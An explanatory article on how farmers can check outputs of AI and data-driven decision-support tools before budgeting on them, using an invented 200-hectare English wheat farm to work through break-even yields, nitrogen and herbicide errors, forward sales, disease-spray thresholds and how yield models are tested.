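# AI decision-support tools in farm management: checking their outputs before budgeting on them

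## The farm budget and the models that feed it

An agricultural decision-support tool is software that turns farm data into a forecast, recommendation or answer to help a farmer make decisions. One tool forecasts wheat yield from satellite images, another calculates a nitrogen rate for each field, and a third is a chatbot that drafts next year's budget from last year's accounts. *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (Joosse, 2024) points out that not all such tools involve artificial intelligence. However, they increasingly use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives its rules from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppliers commonly build these tools into a farm management system, the software that holds a farm's field, machine, stock and financial records.

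The outputs of AI tools affect a farm's finances once they enter its budget. Farmers borrow and spend against that budget months before they find out whether its numbers were right.

### What a farm budgets for

An enterprise budget lists the expected income and costs of one crop or livestock activity, usually per hectare or per head. It separates variable costs, which rise with the area grown (seed, fertiliser, sprays), from overheads, which stay roughly the same whatever the farm grows (machinery, buildings, regular labour). Farmers use it to choose between crops and to see whether a crop is profitable.

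A cash-flow budget lists the farm's receipts and payments by month. Winter wheat sown in October brings in nothing until the following August, or later if the farmer stores the grain, but bills for seed, fertiliser, fungicide, diesel and rent arrive throughout. A farm can therefore show a profit in its enterprise budget and still have no money in June. An operating loan is short-term borrowing that pays for the season's inputs, and the farmer repays it after selling the crop. Lenders generally want to see the budget first, so its yield figure affects both what the farmer plans to spend and what the bank will lend.

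More North American farmers seem to be taking out operating loans. CropLife's *Bushel's 2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use* (2026) reports that 38.9% of surveyed farmers had operating loans, up from 29.6% a year earlier. The respondents were markedly younger than those surveyed the year before, which may account for some of the rise.

### The example farm

The farm in the table is invented, and the worked figures from here on are based on it. It grows only winter wheat, on 200 hectares in England.

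| | Per hectare | Whole farm |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat sales: 8.5 t at £200/t | £1,700 | £340,000 |
| Nitrogen: 219 kg at £1/kg | £219 | £43,800 |
| Other variable costs | £381 | £76,200 |
| Overheads and rent | £900 | £180,000 |
| **Net, before loan repayments** | **£200** | **£40,000** |
| Loan repayments due | £150 | £30,000 |
| **Left after repayments** | **£50** | **£10,000** |

The break-even yield is the yield at which income covers a stated set of costs at a given price. Income per hectare is yield times price, so the break-even yield is cost per hectare divided by price. The farm's costs come to £219 + £381 + £900 = £1,500 a hectare, so at £200 a tonne the break-even yield is £1,500 ÷ £200 = 7.5 t/ha. Loan repayments also take cash, although they are not a cost of growing wheat. Spread over 200 hectares, the £30,000 repayment adds £150 a hectare, which raises the break-even yield to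 £1,650 ÷ £200 = 8.25 t/ha.

The budgeted yield of 8.5 t/ha is only 0.25 t/ha, about 3%, above what the farm needs to meet its repayments from the crop. A forecast about 3% too high is therefore enough to leave it unable to meet them.

A yield of 8.5 t/ha looks optimistic against recent English harvests. Wheat in England averaged 7.1 t/ha over the 2024 to 2026 harvests, down from 8.2 t/ha over the decade before, according to FarmingUK's *Wheat yield slump exposes growing north-south divide* (2026). Defra, the government department for farming, gave a provisional figure of 7.0 t/ha for 2025 in *Provisional cereal and oilseed production estimates for England 2025* (2025). The 2026 average was 7.2 t/ha, and even the best region, the North East, averaged 8.4 t/ha, according to FarmingUK's *England suffers worst cereal and oilseed harvest in over 40 years* (2026). Many farms beat their regional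 average every year, so the example is not absurd, but an average English wheat crop in any of those three years would have fallen short of the example's lower break-even yield.

FarmingUK also reports modelling by the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which is funded by a levy on British growers. In that modelling, a 15% fall in cereal yields cuts the net profit of a representative arable farm by 61% if prices and costs stay the same. The same fall would cost the example farm £51,000 in sales and turn its £40,000 profit into an £11,000 loss. AHDB's farm loses a smaller share of its profit because its margin is higher. The two percentages imply a profit of about a quarter of cereal income, compared with 12% on the example farm.

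### Commitments that come first

The farmer spends or commits most of the £300,000 before anyone knows the yield or the price. Rent and machinery payments are due regardless of either, and seed goes into the ground in autumn. Cooper (2026) reported in *Get ahead with fertiliser orders, advise traders* that in September 2026 traders were already telling farmers to order fertiliser for the following spring to be sure of supplies.

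The 2026 harvest shows how much can change after that point. The crop went in under good conditions in autumn 2025, and COCERAL, the European grain traders' association, and the US Department of Agriculture's Foreign Agricultural Service then forecast UK yields at or slightly above the ten-year average. April brought little rain, heatwaves followed in early summer, and July was the driest on record in England and Wales. AHDB's initial estimate put the UK wheat yield at 6.8 t/ha. *Impact of heatwaves and drought on UK harvest prospects in 2026* (2026), from the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, reports that the spring forecasts implied a total harvest of about 22 million tonnes, while the estimates after the drought implied 19.5 million.

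These forecasters could not have known in March what July would be like, so they had to rely on the crop's condition so far and assume ordinary weather afterwards. A forecast's use in budgeting depends on which costs can still be changed when it arrives. A March forecast can inform spending on later nitrogen dressings and the fungicide programme, but it comes too late to change spending on seed or rent.

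### From a measurement to a budget line

The £43,800 nitrogen line in the budget starts with measurements. A laboratory measures the nitrogen in a soil sample, a satellite records how green the crop is, and the combine harvester's yield monitor has logged what each part of the field yielded in earlier years. The farm management system stores these records by field. A model uses them to estimate the yield the crop can reach and the nitrogen the soil will supply without fertiliser. Other software, sometimes just a formula, converts those estimates into a recommendation of 219 kg/ha. The budget multiplies that rate by £1 per kg and by 200 hectares.

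Irrigation tools work in much the same way. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Irrigation with Artificial Intelligence*, describe one in which field sensors measure soil moisture, temperature, humidity and sunlight. A microcontroller, a small computer on a circuit board, processes the readings and sends them to a central server, where a machine-learning model predicts how much water the crop will need. A farm using the tool would budget for water and pumping based on that prediction.

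Every link can fail, and the failures tend to be hard to notice. The first is missing data. Cloud can hide an English field from an optical satellite for weeks, and yield monitors lose files. Software may fill the gap with the last clear image, data from a neighbouring field or a regional average, and the resulting recommendation looks exactly like one based on complete records.

Confusion over units can cause errors later in the process. The usual British grade of ammonium nitrate is 34.5% nitrogen by weight, so 219 kg of nitrogen requires 635 kg of product. A program that treats 219 as kilograms of product will budget £76 a hectare instead of the true cost of £219, and both figures look plausible. Yields can be misread in a similar way, because crop models often report grain as dry matter, whereas merchants buy grain with roughly 15% water in it. The example farm's 8.5 t/ha is about 7.2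 t/ha of dry matter, and copying the lower figure into the budget will make a sound crop appear to lose money.

The model may also change. Joosse describes machine-learning models as constantly learning while new data join their training sets. In most commercial software, this happens when the supplier retrains the model and releases a new version, whose timing may be unrelated to events on the farm. If the forecast for a field drops by 0.4 t/ha between November and February, the farmer needs a record of the model version to tell whether the crop has suffered or the supplier has updated the software.

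Prices go out of date fastest. Farmers Weekly's *Wheat prices show welcome signs of improvement* (2026) reported that feed wheat was rising in July 2026 on predictions of tighter supply and interruptions to Black Sea shipping. By late October, better global supply prospects and hopes for Russia-Ukraine peace talks had put UK prices under pressure (Jenkins, 2026, *Wheat prices fall as global supply weighs on markets*). In November, CF Fertilisers was temporarily suspending production of Nitram, its ammonium nitrate, at its Billingham plant (Case, 2026, *Warning over UK Nitram production at CF Fertilisers*). A nitrogen price entered into a tool in September would date from when that plant was still running.

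For the example farm, each 10p rise in the price of a kilogram of nitrogen adds £4,380 to the cost. It can also change the recommended rate, because a recommendation that aims for the most profitable rate depends on the ratio of the nitrogen price to the grain price. With nitrogen at £1 a kilogram and wheat at 20p, that ratio is five. An old nitrogen price can therefore make the budget wrong about both the price per kilogram and the number of kilograms needed.

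### The components

Process-based crop simulators are the oldest kind of model in these tools. They simulate a crop's growth one day at a time. Each day the program adds up warmth to estimate the crop's stage of development, calculates how much sunlight the leaves catch, converts that light into plant matter, and checks whether the soil held enough water and nitrogen to support that growth. Late in the season it allocates part of the growth to the grain. Scientists based the equations on plant experiments, so a simulator can produce estimates for combinations of weather and fertiliser that no one has recorded on that farm. The estimates depend on how well the user has described the soil and the crop variety. Many simulators also leave out causes of crop loss, such as disease and storms that flatten the crop.

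Developers train a machine-learned yield predictor on many past examples, each pairing inputs such as rainfall, satellite greenness and soil type with the yield that followed. An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions closely fit those examples, without using any account of how wheat grows. Decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks can all be trained this way. These predictors can pick up patterns that nobody has written an equation for, and they run quickly over thousands of fields. But the training data provide much less evidence about weather, soils, prices or practices outside their range, such as a July drier than any before it.

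Developers also mix the two approaches. One irrigation system that Wei and colleagues review combines a neural network for sequential data with an adjustable lower limit that governs irrigation. In two comparisons with conventional systems over three years of winter wheat, it raised grain yield by 10.3% and net profit by 19.1% in the first, and by 4.4% and 7.4% in the second. Profit rose proportionally more than yield because much of a crop's cost stays the same whether the harvest is good or bad. Such fixed costs also explain why the example farm's margin is thin.

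Language-model advisers are chatbots or agents built on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. A farmer types a question and gets a fluent written answer, often after a search step has fetched advisory documents for the model to use. If the answer includes a nitrogen rate, the model may have copied it from a current official table, calculated it with a separate program, or generated it because similar figures appeared in similar sentences in its training text. The answer reads the same in all three cases, which is a good reason to ask for the source of any number before it goes into a budget.

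An agent is a language model with permission to operate other software. It can open the farm's records, look up a price, fill in a spreadsheet or place an order, choosing each step from the result of the last. Some farm machines already act without waiting for approval. Wei and colleagues, for example, mention a system that detects soil moisture and waters the field by itself. That system does only one thing, and its mistakes show up as a wet or dry field. An agent with access to the accounts can make many kinds of mistake, and it can spend money before anyone has read its reasoning.

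### What farmers use, and what they think of it

Estimates of AI use among farmers vary widely. Bushel (2026), which sells software to the agricultural supply chain, surveyed more than 1,400 farmers in the United States and Canada, and 14% said they were using AI tools on their farm. *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* (St. James, 2026) reports that the marketing firm MorganMyers found in a 2026 survey that 75% of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations.

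Wording explains part of the gap, because more farmers can say they have used a chatbot than that they use AI on the farm today. It cannot explain all of it, as nearly half of the users in the MorganMyers survey, or more than a third of everyone asked, used the tools at least weekly. The mix of farms may also matter, since MorganMyers found less use among row-crop growers than among dairy farmers. *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the firm describes adoption as meaningful but experimental, and the two surveys probably don't support a stronger conclusion.

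The two surveys agree more closely on what farmers use AI for. Among larger farms using AI, Bushel found that 50% used it for business or financial analysis and 25% for yield prediction or agronomy. MorganMyers found that most use was practical and business-focused, and that general-purpose tools were used more than specialist farm platforms. A good deal of AI use therefore seems to affect the budget directly, when someone asks a chatbot about the accounts, with no crop model involved.

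Purdue University in Indiana surveys about 400 American farm operators each month. Their production is worth at least $500,000 a year, so the survey leaves out small farms (Hanrahan, 2026, *Many producers fighting for survival in 2026 survey shows*). Purdue's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026) gives the June results. Some 52% of respondents saw no meaningful benefit from "AI or data-driven tools", while 23% chose higher production as the main benefit, 14% less labour and 11% less risk or uncertainty. With 400 respondents, the sampling error is about five points either way, so "roughly half" is a safer reading than "a majority".

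In the same survey, 63% said recommendations would sometimes be difficult to follow, and another 22% said often. These answers are hard to interpret because a recommendation can be difficult to follow when the farmer cannot see the reasoning or when the sprayer is in use elsewhere that week. Purdue's accounts also differ on what the question covered. The report refers to recommendations from data-driven tools, while Purdue University's press release of the same title (2026) calls them "AI-generated", a narrower category.

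In August, Purdue asked 402 farmers which skill AI had the most potential to improve. Strategic planning came first with 32%, followed by financial management and analysis with 28% and production with 18% (Langemeier and Colussi, 2026, *Farmer Sentiment Rises Again in August as Future Expectations Improve*). Because the question was about potential, the answers do not show that anyone was using AI for planning or finance. They also do not contradict the June result, because a farmer who expects little from AI can still say where it would help most. Strategic planning was also the skill respondents most often said their farm needed to improve (28%), so some of them may have given the same answer to both questions. That explanation fits financial management less well, because only 17% called it their greatest need.

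## Working out what a wrong number would cost

Before judging a model, a farmer can work out how much the farm would lose if the model's output were wrong. This calculation takes a few minutes and doesn't require knowing how the model works. The farmer can then decide which outputs to check carefully and which to accept after a quick look.

A wrong number costs money only if it changes a decision. Suppose a tool forecasts 8.5 t/ha and the example farm harvests 7.5. The missing tonne is worth £200 a hectare, but an accurate forecast would not have increased the yield. The error cost the farm money only if the farmer borrowed, bought inputs or sold grain because of the forecast, and would have acted differently with a better figure.

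### Profit forgone

Profit forgone is the profit from the best choice in hindsight minus the profit from the choice the tool advised. If the advised fertiliser rate earned £180 a hectare and the best rate would have earned £200, the profit forgone is £20 a hectare.

Researchers use other names for this measure and calculate it in slightly different ways. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, call it profit loss and compare each recommendation with the best rate on a yield curve measured in that year, so their figure includes bad luck with the weather that no adviser could have foreseen. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) calls it profit regret and takes the best rate from the average yield response, which excludes most of that luck. A farmer looking back on one season sees only the version that includes luck, so one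 bad year is weak evidence against a tool.

The same error can be harmless in one decision and serious in another. If a model predicts 0.5 t/ha too much wheat at every nitrogen rate, it still identifies the best rate, because that depends on how much extra grain each additional kilogram of nitrogen brings, which the error doesn't change. Wang and Yang demonstrate this on a measured curve, where a prediction that is wrong by 1.5 t/ha still leads to exactly the right rate. But if the example farm borrowed based on a forecast 0.5 t/ha too high, its income would fall £100 a hectare short of the budget, twice what the budget leaves after loan repayments.

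### Nitrogen, where small errors cost little

Suppose wheat on the example farm responds to nitrogen like this, where Y is the yield in t/ha and N is the nitrogen applied in kg/ha:

Y = 3.6 + 0.04N − 0.00008N²

Unfertilised wheat yields 3.6 t/ha. The first kilogram of nitrogen adds about 40 kg of grain, and each further kilogram adds a little less than the one before.

At the farm's price ratio of 5 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, N kilograms of nitrogen cost 0.005N tonnes of grain. Subtracting that from the yield gives the return per hectare, measured in grain:

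R = 3.6 + 0.035N − 0.00008N²

The return is highest at the nitrogen rate where one more kilogram produces just enough extra grain to cover its cost. At that point the slope of R is zero, so 0.035 − 0.00016N = 0 and N = 218.75, or 219 kg/ha to the nearest kilogram. The yield at that rate is 8.5 t/ha, as in the farm's budget.

Missing the best rate by d kilograms, in either direction, loses 0.00008d² tonnes of grain per hectare. Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss.

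| Error in the rate | Grain forgone | Profit forgone per hectare | Over 200 ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg/ha | 0.008 t/ha | £1.60 | £320 |
| 20 kg/ha | 0.032 t/ha | £6.40 | £1,280 |
| 50 kg/ha | 0.2 t/ha | £40 | £8,000 |
| 100 kg/ha | 0.8 t/ha | £160 | £32,000 |

Small errors cost little because changes in the fertiliser bill and in the value of the crop partly offset each other. Applying 20 kg too little gives up £26.40 of grain but saves £20 of nitrogen, a net loss of £6.40. Applying 20 kg too much loses the same amount, because the extra nitrogen costs £20 and adds £13.60 of grain. The invented curve is fairly realistic here, since Wang and Yang found a median loss of 0.023 t/ha for a 20 kg error on measured English curves.

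Large errors cost much more. If the farmer reads a recommendation of 219 kg/ha of nitrogen as 219 kg/ha of ammonium nitrate, the crop gets 143 kg/ha too little nitrogen. This cuts yield by 1.64 t/ha, which is worth £328 a hectare, or about £65,600 over the whole farm. Checking the units is therefore worth far more than refining the recommendation by another 10 kg/ha.

### How far the flat-payoff argument goes

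Economists call a payoff flat when profit barely changes over a wide range of choices around the best one. David Pannell, an Australian agricultural economist, argued in *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) that flat payoffs are common and that his profession had largely ignored their implications. Farmers often have a wide margin for error and can use it to pursue aims that the profit calculation leaves out. Information that only refines a decision is often worth little.

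Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, gives an example of liming acid soils in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 t/ha, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 t/ha earned within 5% of the maximum. A farmer short of cash could choose the low end of that range and give up little profit.

Pannell recounts that in 1975 a researcher named Jardine showed flat fertiliser curves to agronomists and met with "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror". The economist Jock Anderson replied that agricultural economists had always known about flat payoffs, which occur in economic models of all kinds. Anderson thus accepted the mathematics, which is that the slope is close to zero near any smooth maximum. The disagreement is therefore over how wide the flat part is and whether a small percentage of profit matters.

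A loss that is small relative to gross margin can still matter a good deal on a farm with a thin margin. The lime example measures flatness against gross margin, which is income minus variable costs. The example farm's gross margin is £1,100 a hectare, and 5% of that is £55. By this standard, any nitrogen rate between about 160 and 277 kg/ha is close enough to the best. But the budget leaves only £50 a hectare after loan repayments, so a rate at either end of that range would use up all of it.

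Averages can also hide large losses. Suppose half of a field does best with 169 kg of nitrogen and the other half with 269 kg. The average curve for the field peaks at 219 kg, so a tool working from that curve would show no loss at that rate, even though each half is 50 kg away from its own best rate and loses £40 a hectare. Advocates of precision farming use this kind of reasoning to defend varying the rate within a field, but the gain has to cover the cost of finding out which half is which. Losses can also vary between seasons. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's nitrogen advice usually led to little loss, but lost 2 to 3 t/ha in two of 53 seasons.

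Pannell argues in *Risk aversion and fertiliser decisions* that farmers who respond by adding extra nitrogen as insurance gain almost no safety. Profit varies a lot from year to year at every rate, but by nearly the same amount at all rates near the best one. For maize in the United States, Pannell and two co-authors found that a realistic dislike of risk changed the best rate by less than 1 kg/ha. Every field study Pannell lists found that more fertiliser slightly increased risk.

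Many farmers nevertheless worry more about applying too little. Purdue University's *Addressing nitrogen fertilizer uncertainties in corn production* (2026), which describes research on maize trials in eight American states, reports that farmers grow more afraid of losing yield once they have cut the obvious excess. The researchers want advisers to tell farmers how uncertain a recommended rate is and the risk of losing yield by applying less. They estimate that cutting nitrogen by 12% to 16% would bring air and water quality benefits worth $230 million to $350 million. On the example farm, cutting that much from the best rate would lose £11 to £20 a hectare, which is small compared with the wheat income but a large part of the £50 surplus.

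### Herbicide, where one error can destroy the crop

Unlike a nitrogen rate, which can be nearly right, a herbicide generally either suits the crop or harms it. *Top tips for agrochemical crop damage claims*, written for commercial growers by the British law firm Stephens Scown, warns that spraying the wrong chemical can reduce the yield or destroy the crop. The example farm could therefore lose up to £1,700 of income per hectare sprayed. The final loss might be smaller, because the farm would save the cost of later sprays and harvesting and might have time to sow a spring crop.

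A herbicide that suits one crop can damage a similar one. *Avoiding crop damage*, from Ireland's farm advisory body Teagasc, reports that herbicides designed for winter wheat can damage barley if some remains in the sprayer. Even trace amounts of sulfonylurea herbicides, which cereal growers use widely, can harm beans, beet and oilseed rape. A language-model adviser that confuses two products with similar names or uses could therefore make a ruinous mistake, even if the rest of its answer is sensible.

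Losing six hectares of wheat would cost up to £10,200, more than the farm has left after loan repayments. A 20 kg nitrogen error on all 200 hectares would cost less than losing one hectare to the wrong spray.

Information can be valuable in herbicide decisions even when every option is safe for the crop. Pannell (1994), in *The Value of Information in Herbicide Decision Making for Weed Control*, found that adjusting weed control to the weather and the number of weeds could be worth up to 15% of expected gross margin in an Australian wheat example. Fertiliser decisions often have flat payoffs, meaning that profit changes little across a range of rates, but farmers can't assume the same for every input.

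Some losses also last beyond one harvest. Farmers Weekly's *Farmer gutted as contractor error wipes out asparagus crop* describes a contractor who ploughed past the intended boundary and destroyed a hectare of asparagus on the Wirral, in north-west England. The plants had been in the ground for three years and were about to give their first full harvest. The farmer expected it to take another three years to replace them. That was a human mistake, but a wrong field boundary in a machine's guidance system could do the same damage.

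### Selling grain before the harvest

In a forward sale, the farmer agrees a price and a tonnage months before delivery. Suppose the example farm relies on its 8.5 t/ha forecast to sell 7 t/ha forward, or 1,400 tonnes, at £200 a tonne, leaving 1.5 t/ha unsold as a margin. If it harvests only 6 t/ha, or 1,200 tonnes, it has to buy 200 tonnes to fill the contract. At a market price of £240, the farm would pay £40 a tonne more than it receives for that grain and lose £8,000.

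The farm also misses out on £48,000 from the higher price on the 1,200 tonnes it did grow. But that follows from fixing the price, and the same contract would have protected the farm if prices had fallen. Only the £8,000 comes from overestimating the yield, because a farm that had sold 6 t/ha forward would have avoided it. If the price had fallen by £40 a tonne instead, the farm would have made £8,000 by buying cheaper grain to deliver.

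A poor harvest does not release the farmer from the contract. Under the 2021 standard contract from the Agricultural Industries Confederation (AIC), a seller who runs short must supply grain grown elsewhere in the UK. The contract excuses delays caused by an act of God, but a farmer would probably struggle to rely on that clause while other farms still had wheat to sell. The contract also lets the seller deliver up to 5% or 15 tonnes less than agreed, whichever is less. Here the limit is 15 tonnes, so the farm could buy 185 tonnes and reduce its loss to £7,400. If it delivered only its own 1,200 tonnes, the buyer could claim for the full 200-tonne shortfall.

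Low yields and rising prices can occur together. FarmingUK's *Third consecutive small wheat harvest puts UK market under pressure* (2026) reported in September that the UK had produced 11.6 million tonnes of wheat and that feed wheat futures had risen 17% since July. A 17% rise would add £34 to a £200 price. The link between yields and prices is weak, because world supplies also affect British prices, as they did that October.

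Farmers Weekly's *Poor harvest leads to grain contract losses* describes a Hampshire farmer who had sold 578 tonnes of malting barley forward at £100 a tonne. The crop produced 310 tonnes and the price rose to £160, so the missing 268 tonnes would have cost about £16,000. An arbitrator advised farmers in this position to tell the buyer early and agree a settlement price before the market rose further. In future, they could also sell the crop from a stated area instead of a stated tonnage. Purdue University's *Drought could cost farmers with future delivery contracts* lists options including buying back part of the contract or buying grain futures, which gain value if prices keep rising.

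### Acting on a probability

Many tools give a probability, such as the chance that disease will reach a damaging level. Weather researchers have a simple rule for using one, which Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces to work by Murphy in 1966 and 1977. Call the cost of protection C and the loss it would prevent L. A farmer who protects the crop pays C whatever happens. A farmer who does nothing loses L with probability p, an average of p × L. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or when:

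p > C ÷ L

L should include only the loss that the action can avoid. If disease would cost the example farm £250 a hectare and a £40 fungicide would save £200 of that, L is £200. The threshold is £40 ÷ £200 = 0.2, so the farmer should spray when the chance of disease is above 20%.

Suppose the tool gives a 0.15 probability of disease, but disease actually follows such forecasts 30% of the time. The farmer does not spray and loses an average of 0.30 × £200 = £60 a hectare, whereas spraying would have cost £40. The error costs £20 a hectare on average, or £4,000 over the farm. In any one year, not spraying leaves the farm £160 a hectare worse off if disease comes and £40 better off if it does not, so the wrong advice would appear to have saved money in seven years out of ten.

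A larger error can cost nothing. If the tool gives 0.30 and the true frequency is 0.60, the farmer still sprays, which is the right decision. Errors matter when they put the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold, so a farmer checking this tool should focus on how accurate its forecasts are around 0.2.

The rule also limits how much a forecast can be worth. If disease comes in 20% of years, always spraying and never spraying both cost an average of £40 a hectare. A perfect forecast would let the farmer spray only in those years, at an average cost of £8, saving £32. If disease came in 60% of years, spraying every year would already make sense, and a perfect forecast would save only £16. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the general result that a forecast's relative value peaks where C ÷ L equals the event's usual frequency.

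Comparing averages makes sense for a farm that can afford a bad year. Stephenson shows that someone who mainly fears a very large total loss should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's example of 30 daily forecasts of a rare hazard, average losses were lowest when the system gave warnings on 8% of the harmless days, but the risk of an extreme total loss was lowest at 23%. The example farm has only £50 a hectare to spare, so its owner could reasonably spray at a probability somewhat below 0.2.

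### Matching the check to the decision

How much checking an output needs depends on more than the size of the loss. Farmers can correct some mistakes cheaply if they find them in time, and can sometimes delay a decision until better information arrives. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to decisions that can be delayed. Waiting makes sense when the next forecast is likely to improve enough to justify the cost of delay. Splitting a decision similarly lets a farmer make part of it later, with better information. A farm that sells 3 t/ha forward in March and considers selling more in June has less to buy back if the crop fails.

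The table applies these considerations to the example farm, with the decisions that need least checking at the top.

| Decision | What an error could cost | Can the farmer undo it? | Time left to correct it | Checking it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the nitrogen rate by 20 kg/ha | £6.40/ha, or £1,280 in all | Partly, by changing later dressings | Weeks | A quick comparison with standard advice |
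| Skipping a £40 fungicide | £20/ha on average in the example above; £160/ha in a disease year | No, once disease has done its damage | Days | A record of how often disease followed the tool's forecasts |
| Selling 7 t/ha forward | £8,000 if the crop is 1 t/ha short and the price rises £40 | Only by buying grain at the market price | Until the delivery period ends | A comparison with the farm's own poor harvests before signing |
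| Borrowing against 8.5 t/ha | Missed loan repayments if the yield is more than 0.25 t/ha lower | Partly, by cutting later spending | Months, but with fewer costs left to cut | A second budget using a poor yield |
| Ordering and spreading the season's nitrogen | £328/ha if the farmer confuses nitrogen with product | Partly, by buying and spreading more | Until the last useful dressing | Units and total tonnage worked out by hand |
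| Choosing a herbicide | Up to £1,700/ha | No | None after spraying | Product, crop and dose checked against the label every time, with a qualified adviser's approval for anything unfamiliar |

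## Checking a yield, price or weather forecast

A forecast 0.25 t/ha too high would leave the example farm unable to meet its loan repayments from the crop. A yield model's typical error is often several times that size. Published accuracy figures can also come from tests much easier than forecasting next year's harvest, so a farmer needs to know how the developer tested a model before budgeting on its output.

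### How a yield model turns weather into a yield

Each example in a yield model's training data covers one place in one year. If the inputs include satellite greenness, the developer usually calculates it from the red and near-infrared light the crop reflects. Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, used 16 daily weather measurements for counties in the American Corn Belt, from 10 April to 6 November each year. For most of their models, they condensed the measurements into averages, extremes and other summaries of three-month periods, and added figures on each county's earlier yields.

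A linear regression multiplies each input by a number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The lasso is a linear regression whose coefficients minimise this quantity:

average squared error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' sizes, ignoring their signs)

The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets how strongly. Many coefficients end up at zero, so the model uses only some of its inputs. This reduces overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data that won't recur.

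A decision tree sorts the training examples into groups by a series of questions, such as whether July rainfall was below 40 mm. Its forecast for a new case is the average yield of the group the case falls into. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees (200 in Gupta and colleagues' experiment). Since every forecast is an average of past yields, a random forest can't forecast a yield below the lowest or above the highest in its training data. A linear regression can forecast yields outside that range, but the relationship it relies on may not hold there.

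*VITA* (Hasan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2025) predicts yields with a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. The model's inputs are seven years of weekly weather and the yields from the first six of those years. The past yields stand in for soil and management. The researchers first trained the model on weather alone, hiding some of 31 weather variables and adjusting the model until it could fill them in from the rest. This stage, called pretraining, helps because weather records are far more plentiful than yield records. The researchers then trained the model on yields.

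### Random splits and held-out years

Developers test a model on records that they left out of its training data. In a random split, they pick these records by chance, perhaps a fifth of the total. For most test records, the training data then includes records from the same season and from nearby places that had the same drought or wet harvest. The test therefore measures how well the model fills gaps in a season whose results are mostly known, whereas a farmer budgeting for next year needs a forecast for a season with no known yields.

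Testing on a held-out year is closer to the farmer's situation. The developer removes every record from one season, trains the model on other seasons (preferably only earlier ones), and compares its forecasts for the removed season with what farms harvested.

Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters. They forecast county maize yields for 2012, when drought cut the average US yield by about 13%, and for 2013, a normal year. For comparison, they trained a lasso regression model on 80% of the 2012 records and tested it on the other 20%.

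| Model | Trained on | Tested on | R² | Typical error, bushels/acre | Typical error, t/ha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 80% of 2012 records | The other 20% | 0.79 | 19 | 1.2 |
| Lasso | 1980–2011 | 2012 | 0.41 | 31 | 2.0 |
| Random forest | 1980–2011 | 2012 | 0.14 | 38 | 2.4 |
| VITA | Earlier years | 2012 | 0.56 | 27 | 1.7 |
| Lasso | Earlier years | 2013 | 0.40 | 24 | 1.5 |
| VITA | Earlier years | 2013 | 0.58 | 20 | 1.3 |

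R² compares a model's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting that year's true average yield for every county. A perfect model has an R² of 1, one that does only as well as the average has 0, and one that does worse has a negative value. The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

The lasso's error rose from 19 to 31 bushels when its training data excluded yields from 2012. Gupta and colleagues treat the random-split result as an upper bound on what the other models could achieve. A supplier who published only the random-split result would be reporting the accuracy of a forecast that no one could have made before the harvest.

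The lasso's R² was as low in 2013, when the weather was ordinary, as it was during the drought. Much of the accuracy in the random split therefore seems to have come from training on other yields from the same season.

R² can also stay almost the same when the error changes enough to matter to a budget. VITA's R² was similar in both years, but its typical error was 27 bushels in the 2012 drought and 20 the year after. R² measures error relative to the variation in yields, and yields varied more between counties in 2012, so the larger error did not lower it much. A farmer should therefore ask for the error in tonnes per hectare.

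Surprisingly, the random forest's forecasts for 2012 were too low by an average of 19 bushels, despite the drought. (Gupta and colleagues report this error as +19 because they subtract the forecast from the observed yield.) One possible reason is that the earlier bad years they identify (1983, 1988, 1993 and 2002) came when maize yields were generally lower. A tree that grouped 2012 with those years would forecast yields typical of older varieties. Hasan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, forecast the 2014–2018 harvests less accurately when they trained it on 30 years of data (R² of 0.31) than on 15 (0.44).

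In 2013 the lasso model's forecasts were 15 bushels too high on average. A model may not err in the same direction every year, so a farmer can't correct its forecasts by subtracting a fixed amount.

All these results come from models that had weather data for the whole growing season, so a March forecast would presumably have been less accurate. Hasan and colleagues also ran a test in which the weather data stopped at the end of July, which is closer to how official American forecasts work. For a budget, the useful test uses only the information available when the farmer would receive the forecast.

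### Unfamiliar conditions

A held-out year tests a model on unfamiliar conditions only if that year was unusual. Hasan and colleagues picked the five years between 2000 and 2018 in which maize yields were furthest from their recent average, including years with droughts and years with record harvests. The VITA model had an R² of 0.73 in those years. A regression modelled on the US Department of Agriculture's method had an R² of 0.23, compared with about 0.5 over 2014–2018. A supplier's accuracy figure averaged over ordinary years would not have shown that weakness.

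VITA's pretraining data ran from 1984 to 2022, so it included the weather of the 2012 drought, though not the yields. Anyone using such a model in 2012 could not have pretrained it on that summer's weather. VITA's lead in 2012 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model can cope with unprecedented weather.

Data from other regions may partly make up for a short local record, because a summer with no precedent in one place can be ordinary in another. Hasan and colleagues found that pretraining on weather from outside the United States improved forecasts within it. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* reports that models can predict such extremes by learning from other regions. Farmers therefore have reason to ask a supplier where its training data come from, as well as how many years they cover.

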